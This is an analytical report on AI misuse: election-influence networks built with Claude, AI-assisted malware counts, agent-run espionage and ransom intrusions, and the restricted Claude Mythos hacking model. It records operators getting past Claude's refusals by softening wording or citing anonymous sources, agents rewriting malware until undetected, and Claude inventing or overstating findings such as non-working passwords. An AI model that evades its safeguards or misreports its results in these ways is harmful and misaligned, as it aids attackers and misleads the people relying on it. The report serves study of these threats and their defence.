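BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections. It marketed the product as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The main target was Malaysia. The company loaded census data and millions of voter records into the system so a client could aim messages about race, religion and royalty at each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before it used them for political manipulation. It also included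 a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

Claude refused some of this. For example, it flagged one dossier as material for political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

According to the company's own dashboards, the fake accounts generated millions of views for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures. They are little evidence of Malaysian opinion, because the operators could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

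Both networks rated Category Two. Each spread its material over websites and social media, but Anthropic found no sign that real communities had picked it up. Adding accounts doesn't raise the category if they mostly repost one another, so a thousand bots can rate no higher than a few dozen. A model had made the articles, the personas and even the management software easy to produce, but neither company had found a way to get Malaysians or Brazilians to read the articles.

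### A radio station in Bangui

The operation in the Central African Republic was rated Category Four. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, two years before GPT-2 was released. Anthropic linked the operator to Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

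The operator supplied the talking points, which favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read as if a local journalist had written them. It also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When the operator asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

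Much of this was the same kind of work Claude did for the French agency, rewriting material to order and hiding its origin. But here Lengo Songo broadcast the content every day, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. Wagner had acquired its audience years earlier by paying for the radio station.

Category Four is slightly generous, since Nimmo meant it for content that spreads from social media into the mainstream press, and Lengo Songo was part of the operation from the start. In the same report, Anthropic gave only Category Two to an Iranian opposition network with its own television and shortwave radio, because the material spread through the network's own outlets. The local news coverage in Bangui may justify the difference, but investigators could reasonably disagree.

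Publishing through a state broadcaster doesn't guarantee many readers either. Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT. Some of Claude's text was broadcast. One of the posts that Anthropic could match exactly to Claude's text, on a Telegram channel for Moldova, had about 2,000 views.

### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI uses the same scale, so its reports are a check on Anthropic's. None of the five operations OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Russian campaign behind the supposed institute in Israel, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, reached the lower end of Category Three. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but OpenAI thought the infrastructure mattered more than the audience.

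The ratings rose sharply two months later, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the campaigns were rated Four and Five and were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. This seems to contradict the pattern in Anthropic's cases.

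The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", was the Category Five. It worked through a fake research centre in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre had real employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seems to have been their own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But they mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI did not see it produce campaign material. The highest-rated operation that OpenAI has found therefore owed its reach largely to people. Some of the evidence for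 its success comes from the operators' own reports, which they had reason to exaggerate because they were writing to a superior.

The Iranian campaign is harder to dismiss as a reason to limit models. Its operators used ChatGPT both to edit articles and to distribute them by pitching them to editors, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of them under invented bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The Iranians had about 1% as many articles as the French agency but rated two categories higher, because each editor they deceived gave them access to an existing readership. The weak point was how outlets checked freelance contributors, and newspapers can tighten those checks without anyone restricting a model.

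### The swarm forecast

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, argues that cases like these are a poor guide to what is coming. Its 22 authors include political scientists, psychologists, computer scientists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses as they arrive. A swarm also needs little human supervision and can work across platforms.

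Older botnets repeat a message on a schedule. A swarm of fake accounts run with language models could map a social network, find communities likely to be receptive and send in personas that speak like the people there. It could try thousands of versions of a message and spread whichever worked best. Because the accounts would differ in wording and rhythm, they might escape detectors that look for suspicious similarity. They could also stay in a group for months or years and become familiar members.

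Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to voices that seem independent. One operator with a thousand personas could make a fringe view look common in several communities at once. The operator could also drive a journalist or politician out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous, or fill the web with text for other companies' models to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues think the pro-Russian "Pravda" network already does the last of these, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

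Most of the evidence is about individual parts of a swarm. Language models persuade people in experiments, agents coordinate in simulations, and faked media appeared in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the same result can also support the forecast that AI would make little difference, because the agency had plenty of content and still reached few people.

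The disagreement is about why audiences are scarce. Part of winning a community's trust is labour that an agent can do cheaply, such as answering strangers, remembering what they said and turning up every day. If labour was the obstacle, swarms will get the audiences that the French and Turkish companies didn't. But people also have limited time to read, and a swarm would compete for it with every other swarm. None of the operations described so far shows which obstacle matters more, because none tried patient conversation on a large scale.

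A follow-up paper on Africa is more cautious about timing. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe a ladder of four levels:

1. People use a model to write, translate or vary content.
2. Many synthetic personas keep distinct identities, but people largely direct them.
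3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves.

The Bangui operation is at the first level of this ladder, and the French and Malaysian networks are at about the second. Automation alone does not move a campaign up. One man in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude invent news for videos in fixed batches, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. Anthropic called the system semi-autonomous, but nothing suggests that it learned from its viewers.

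The follow-up paper predicts that hybrid operations will appear before swarms, with models supplying volume and translation while people supply judgement, local knowledge and credible accounts. Dark Clark, which OpenAI disclosed the same month, looks much like such a hybrid. Ethiopia already has many of the human components. Its government organises a "media army" and pays activists and influencers. Former officials have also shared AI-generated images and songs that promote the country's claim to a Red Sea port. Mali is more fragmented, with the army, armed groups and foreign powers promoting rival versions of the war.

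A swarm's audience in Africa also depends heavily on factors outside the model. Only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used news source in a survey of 38 countries. This limits a swarm's direct reach, but the people who are online include the journalists, officials and teachers whose opinions feed radio talk shows. Models write less convincingly in many African languages, which hinders a swarm, but moderation software is also less reliable in them, which helps it.

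### Limits on models and limits on platforms

For all their alarm, Schroeder and colleagues ask for few limits on models. Most of the 2025 proposals are addressed to social networks or to governments that regulate them:

- continuous, publicly audited monitoring for coordinated accounts
- optional filters that let users hide posts likely to come from a swarm
- stronger proof that an account belongs to a person, with room for verified people to post anonymously
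- no advertising revenue for content that swarms spread
- access to platform data for outside researchers, and an international observatory that publishes incidents

Schroeder and colleagues make one clear demand of AI developers, that leading laboratories submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". OpenAI had dropped roughly that kind of test from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A stress test only measures a model, and they do not say what score should stop a release. The African follow-up lists models among the layers that need governing, but its detailed safeguards concern platforms, local journalism, community radio and joint monitoring by regional bodies such as the African Union.

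This emphasis makes sense if audiences are the scarce resource, because platforms control access to them. But platforms' measures also harm some people. Millions have no identity documents, and dissidents may need accounts that nobody can trace to them. A government may also punish a platform for enforcing its rules, as Uganda's did when it blocked Facebook after the company suspended government-linked accounts before the 2021 election.

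A developer's ban ends one customer's access without changing the model's abilities or the platform, and customers come back. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50. Bans are still worth having, as this tip shows, because a developer can see a campaign while its organisers are planning it and can warn companies that would otherwise notice it only after publication.

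### What low engagement may hide

Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings don't show how they would have done if left running. This may well apply to the Malaysian platform, whose operators registered their news site only in May 2026. If so, monitoring and bans partly explain the small audiences, and it would be a mistake for a developer to drop both measures because the campaigns looked weak.

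Early disruption explains less in the cases of the French network, which had already published nearly 9,000 articles, and fox8, which was still running when the researchers collected its tweets. It doesn't fit Stop News either, a network with its own AI-made news brand. OpenAI first exposed Stop News in October 2024 and rated it Category Three, largely because of apparent partnerships with other organisations. Ten months later, in August 2025, the brand's main X account had 172 followers. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or that the media had cited them.

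The sample is a larger problem, because developers find only the operations that use their own models and make a detectable mistake. Yang and Menczer's worry about more careful operators applies to all of these cases. Once a campaign's content leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to follow it. Developers also rate the damage done with their own products, so they have some interest in finding that it was small, though OpenAI's Category Five rating suggests that they don't always find this.

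The Breakout Scale was designed for campaigns meant to spread. The French agency wrote its articles partly to raise its sites' search rankings, and a reader who arrives from a search may leave no like or comment. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for campaigns that seek virality but poorly for those that can succeed without wide exposure, such as by building relationships or becoming established in a community. Anthropic had raised the same concern in April 2025. OpenAI had a similar problem with an operation whose public posts rated a low Category Two, because it had too little evidence to judge the operation's covert approaches to individuals.

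A low rating can miss danger to individuals, as the Iranian opposition network in Anthropic's report shows. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate him. They then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was helping to write the replies. The network also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, the same as the French agency's unread articles. The audience was tiny, but the contacts thought they knew the sender, and talking politics with an impostor could be dangerous for someone in Iran with an arrest record.

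## What malware samples and banned accounts show about AI-written malware

Between June and August 2026, two companies published seemingly conflicting figures on AI-assisted malware. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, searched its customers' machines for 405 malware files connected with AI and found only 12 of them. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking and found that 560 of them, or 67%, had used its model Claude to develop malware. Going by the first figure, limits on language models would prevent very little harm from malware, but going by the second, they might prevent a lot.

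### Twelve files out of 405

The lower figure comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Sara McBroom of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. Unit 42 took the files from the company's own analysis service, published research, and VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. Its criteria were deliberately broad and covered any file where AI was part of how it worked, how it reached victims, or just its branding. The collection therefore includes both ransomware (malware that locks up data until the victim pays) driven by a language model and ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

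Unit 42 then looked for these 405 files in records from customers' computers. Twelve had appeared on computers in three countries, and the company's software raised an alert for every one. A separate set of records, of files that customers' systems had forwarded for analysis, contained 15 to 20. The remaining 97% or so seem to exist only in test environments and public collections. Demonstrations were the most common type among them, including ransomware that demanded payment to an address from which nobody can withdraw money. Others came from organisations testing their own defences, or were conventional malware posing as an AI product.

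Of the 12 files, the study gives specific evidence that a language model helped to write the malware itself only for those from one family, the ransomware program FunkSec. Eight of the 12 are versions of FunkSec. (The study's text gives the number as seven, but its list has eight, which the total of 12 requires.) Several researchers believe a model helped to write the program. Its developer built at least seven versions in six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance. The most widespread of the 12 files was a recipe app with a hidden back door, found at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" but describes no AI in its code. Another file was included only because it was distributed with lures that used AI brands.

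The study's data is also older than its title suggests. The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before publication and before most of the cases in the rest of this section.

A second weakness is that Unit 42 searched for exact files, identifying each by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. If a criminal has a model write a new version for every victim, a search for known fingerprints will miss nearly all of them. One would expect AI to make such versions easy to produce. The list also cannot include malware that nobody has recognised as malware. Palo Alto Networks' products caught all 12, but that is little evidence about files that nobody has caught. The company has an interest in the result, and the study recommends its products by name.

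### What Anthropic counted

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied people who had asked a model for help. They examined 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the things attackers do, and recorded 13,873 actions.

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Among them, 560 developed malware and about 65% tried to disguise their code or files. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. But "malware development" is a broad category here, and its examples include custom scripts and tools for managing many accounts automatically, which most people wouldn't call malware.

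Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm had resulted or could result. Guru and colleagues add these three parts, whereas security specialists usually multiply such factors, so that a zero for any one makes the total zero. Suppose each part were worth a third of the points, and a user with clear criminal intent got a working program out of Claude but had no known victim. Addition could give that user 67, while multiplication would give zero. Anthropic wants to notice such a person before there is a victim, so addition suits its purpose. But the score measures how worrying a case is and, as Guru and colleagues say, does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

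The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Nearly all of these accounts were probably rated medium. The telecommunications company Verizon used 11 months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, a blog post about that report, gives the share rated high or critical as under 1% of 793 accounts, or seven at most.

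Guru and colleagues concede that some of the rise may come from better detection. They also found that requests to develop tools fell by 12% between the two halves, while requests to find out which user accounts exist on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. A person who asks for help finding those accounts has usually broken in already. The shift is decent evidence that people misusing Claude were moving from preparation to live attacks, but much weaker evidence that there were more of them, because Anthropic selected the accounts it studied for their detail and did not count every case of misuse.

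Anthropic's commercial interest is less simple than Palo Alto Networks'. Announcing that hundreds of customers used its product to write malware is probably embarrassing for the company. But the announcement also advertises the monitoring that caught them, and it makes the model look capable because criminals found it useful.

### Why both counts can be right

| | Unit 42 | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
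| Unit counted | Malware files with any link to AI | Accounts banned for malicious hacking |
| Selection | Files that somebody had already found and collected | Accounts with enough detail to classify |
| Period | December 2024 to June 2025, on customers' computers | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Part of an attack observed | Arrival on a protected machine | Requests to the model, mostly in preparation |
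| Main result | 12 of 405 appeared on customers' computers | 560 of 832 developed malware |

The 3% is a share of files and the 67% is a share of accounts, and neither study estimates how much of the world's malware models have written. Unit 42 could count malware from the 560 users only if their files reached its collection, so its count could still be 12 even if all of them had infected somebody. Anthropic's count of 560 doesn't depend on whether any of those users infected anyone. The two studies' periods also overlap by only about four months.

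Most likely, many people use models to write malware but far fewer get it to work against a defended target. Unit 42 makes the same point, distinguishing between writing a sample and deploying it successfully. This also fits Anderljung and Hazell's judgement of AI-written malware in 2023.

Anthropic's data also support Unit 42's view that the malware is ordinary. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used the data to compare what people had developed with Claude's help to known malware. In the median case, 55 known examples performed the same functions. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. The marginal risk of the code alone therefore looks small, though not zero, because someone who could not have adapted any of those 55 examples may still get a working program from a model. Verizon, which sells security services, concluded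 that AI mostly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders can already detect. CGTN (2026) reported that Verizon also said this assessment might already be obsolete.

### Whether AI helps malware escape detection

The two companies disagree more directly about detection. Unit 42 wrote of AI in malware: "It changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." Less than a month later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report that also covered the French and Malaysian networks of fake accounts. It describes a Russian-linked espionage group whose AI agents revised the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. The agents were set up to keep revising it until it went undetected.

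Anthropic found that the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group.

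Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "detected". Older antivirus software recognises a malicious file by its signature, a pattern taken from previously seen files. Behavioural detection monitors what a running program does, such as disabling security software or collecting passwords. A rewritten program can have a new signature and still do the same things. Unit 42 argued in another analysis that the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's.

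In a smaller case from June 2026, the security company Huntress recovered a script that an intruder had used to map a victim's network. The script had several marks of AI authorship, including excessive colours in its output and a title containing "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reported that signatures were no use against the script because it was a one-off, and recommended looking for malicious behaviour instead. Huntress sells that kind of monitoring, but that does not affect the reasoning. The rest of the intrusion was conventional and began with a stolen login.

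Anthropic concludes from the Russian-linked group's case only that AI threatens defenders' ability to hinder attackers with static detections alone, and that capable groups can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders write them. It does not report whether the revised malware evaded good behavioural detection, or for how long. Spies rewrote detected malware long before language models existed, but the work took time and skilled people, so each new detection slowed them down.

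Unit 42's claim therefore holds for its 12 files, where nothing about AI authorship made the malware harder to catch. It is too strong as a general rule because a group with agents can respond to being caught within its next few attempts, and a fixed collection of samples doesn't capture that response. Settling the question would require measuring how long a new detection remains useful against a group like this one, and neither company has published such a figure.

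### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking involved almost no malware. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

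People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. Human operators approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied overwhelmingly on ready-made, open-source security tools. Claude's safeguards did not stop the group at first, but the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

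Claude also overstated its findings often and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts objected first to the lack of evidence. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, with existing detections. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared technical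 indicators privately with its partners. That may have helped the partners, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Some experts also doubted the figure of 80% to 90%. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked like a hybrid, with AI doing the repetitive work and people supervising the critical decisions. She thought existing automation could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but probably overstated.

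Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework that directed Claude was the hardest part, and that people did it. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, and said it still needed a human operator. The percentage therefore describes only how people and software divided the work during the attacks. It excludes the preparation and doesn't reflect how much each task mattered, even though a two-minute decision can matter more than four hours of scanning.

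Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. Both companies had a stake in the argument. Anthropic's report urged security teams to adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and Meta was then a leading publisher of open-weight models. Other critics wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model whose developer could watch them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the network company Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work, but there is no public evidence to show which is right.

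### Attacks run by a model

The later evidence mostly favours Anthropic's view that the campaign was the start of a trend, whatever the right percentage was. Some of it comes from Unit 42, which published *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) eight days after its reassuring malware study. The report describes a ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated for a victim, in which one person's AI agents broke into a company's network and took control of important systems in under ten hours. Human specialists would normally need about two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour days, the agents were at least eight times as fast.

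The attacker needed neither a previously unknown software flaw nor exceptional skill, and had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the victim's security. Some of what is known comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the negotiations that the attack used frontier models, but investigators also saw traces of several agents working in parallel. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an outside analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, called it a human-directed intrusion in which AI handled delegated tactical work. The sceptics said something similar about the Chinese campaign, but it now sounds less reassuring.

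Anthropic's September report found the same pattern among criminals. People it linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 digital access keys, which covered the cloud accounts of over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. In most of the report's hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack directly. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published in November, described further campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had already described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use in May. Google sells both AI models and security services, so it has a commercial interest in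 this claim.

Palo Alto Networks likewise profits from both messages, since each encourages customers to buy from it. Its malware study tells customers that the products they already have are working, while its *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that defenders need agents to fight agents. The two messages are compatible because the first concerns files and the second concerns whole attacks.

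Counting malware files becomes less informative as attacks move in this direction. The Chinese group used mostly existing tools, so its campaign would have added little or nothing to a collection of AI-written malware. The number of techniques an attacker uses is not a good measure of risk either. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the techniques in their catalogue, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because Claude linked the steps of the attack together and carried them out.

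The attacker's own skill also seems to matter less. Among the banned accounts, the correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. But the score measures how concerning an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded, so an unskilled hacker who makes alarming requests can score highly without ever breaking into a system.

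### Where a limit would act

Banning an account does not remove malware that a model has already written for the user, so a developer that wants to prevent this harm has to make the model refuse the request. The case for refusing is modest, because much similar malware already exists and good defences are effective at catching it. Under Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, intervening at a later stage is often enough. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals also hinder defenders.

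A model that runs an attack has to keep working until the attack is over. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch the whole sequence of requests and stop it partway through. A single request to check a network for weaknesses could come from a security consultant doing routine work, but a sequence that checks 30 organisations on several continents and then sorts their stolen data suggests an attack. Seeing the whole sequence therefore gives the developer a better chance of making the targeted intervention that Anderljung and Hazell ask for.

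In Guru and colleagues' data, malware development and disguise were so common among the banned accounts that they hardly separated dangerous users from the rest. Movement inside a victim's network was rare, but the 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which rates such activity as especially harmful. It still seems sensible to watch most closely for signs that someone is already inside a network, because mistakes there would lock out fewer honest programmers than a general block on suspicious code would.

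In 2025 Anthropic took ten days to map the Chinese campaign, banning accounts as it found them, but the attack that Unit 42 investigated was over in less than ten hours. Human investigators can end a long campaign, but only an automatic block can interrupt an attack that fast. Anthropic has since added real-time blocks to its most capable models for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or extracting data in bulk, and lets verified defenders apply for access to dual-use functions. It has also restricted the release of Claude Mythos, its strongest hacking model. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos-class models, which is encouraging, though it could report only the misuse it had detected.

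Verifying who owns an account doesn't establish who is using it. One of the ShinyHunters intruders stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer who checked that customer's identity would have found a legitimate business. Attackers can also switch to another provider. Unit 42 traced an autonomous hacking campaign to a Chinese-speaking operator who was using DeepSeek.

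## Claude Mythos, a model held back for its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was general-purpose, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. That makes the ability hard to remove, since repairing software requires knowing how it breaks. A developer can instead restrict who uses the model or screen their requests. Anthropic restricted access first and added screening two months later.

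Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It worked almost entirely without human direction. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The makers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. Readers in April therefore had to rely largely on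 Anthropic's word for the total.

Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Choosing the makers of widely used software made sense because one repair to a browser protects everyone who installs the update. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

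### What outsiders measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the main outside test, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first gave the model isolated exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, and no model had completed any of these before April 2025.

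Real attacks require many steps in a row, so the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, a task it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finishes three in ten attempts would get about 96% of steps right, and raising that to about 98% would double the number of finished attempts. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain how a modest gain in reliability can take a model from failing most attempts to finishing most of them.

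Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments developers charge for. That many would cost at most $12,500 at the price Anthropic set for Glasswing members once their credits ran out, and at most $4,000 with Mythos 5.2, released in November. The institute found that the model it tested was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results.

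The simulated network was an easy target in some respects, because the testers gave the model a way in, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but it was unsure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, took this as a reason to doubt that the "much-hyped" model was as grave a threat as Anthropic suggested.

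In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is firmer evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, which would multiply them by 2.8 in a year. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

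None of this resolved Quinn's doubt about well-defended systems. The ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated makes that doubt less reassuring, because the victim was a real company. But one victim is little evidence of how the same agents would fare against a stronger defence.

Later versions got better at finding flaws. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published, and it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for the previous version. Some published flaws might have been in the training data, so finding new ones is better evidence. Mozilla had been using successive Claude models all year to remove bugs from its Firefox browser, and each round left fewer and subtler ones. Even so, a Mozilla engineer told Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

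### From fifty organisations to an application form

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public with safeguards; Glasswing members get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
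| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 goes to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners |
| 6 October | Security teams and individuals can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replace the September versions |

The June expansion brought in companies that run power, water, health care and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Anthropic was still keeping models of this class from the public because it lacked adequate safeguards. A week later, Anthropic decided its safeguards were adequate.

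Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. They did the same with suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented any progress on its hacking tests, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also started keeping all traffic to the two models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

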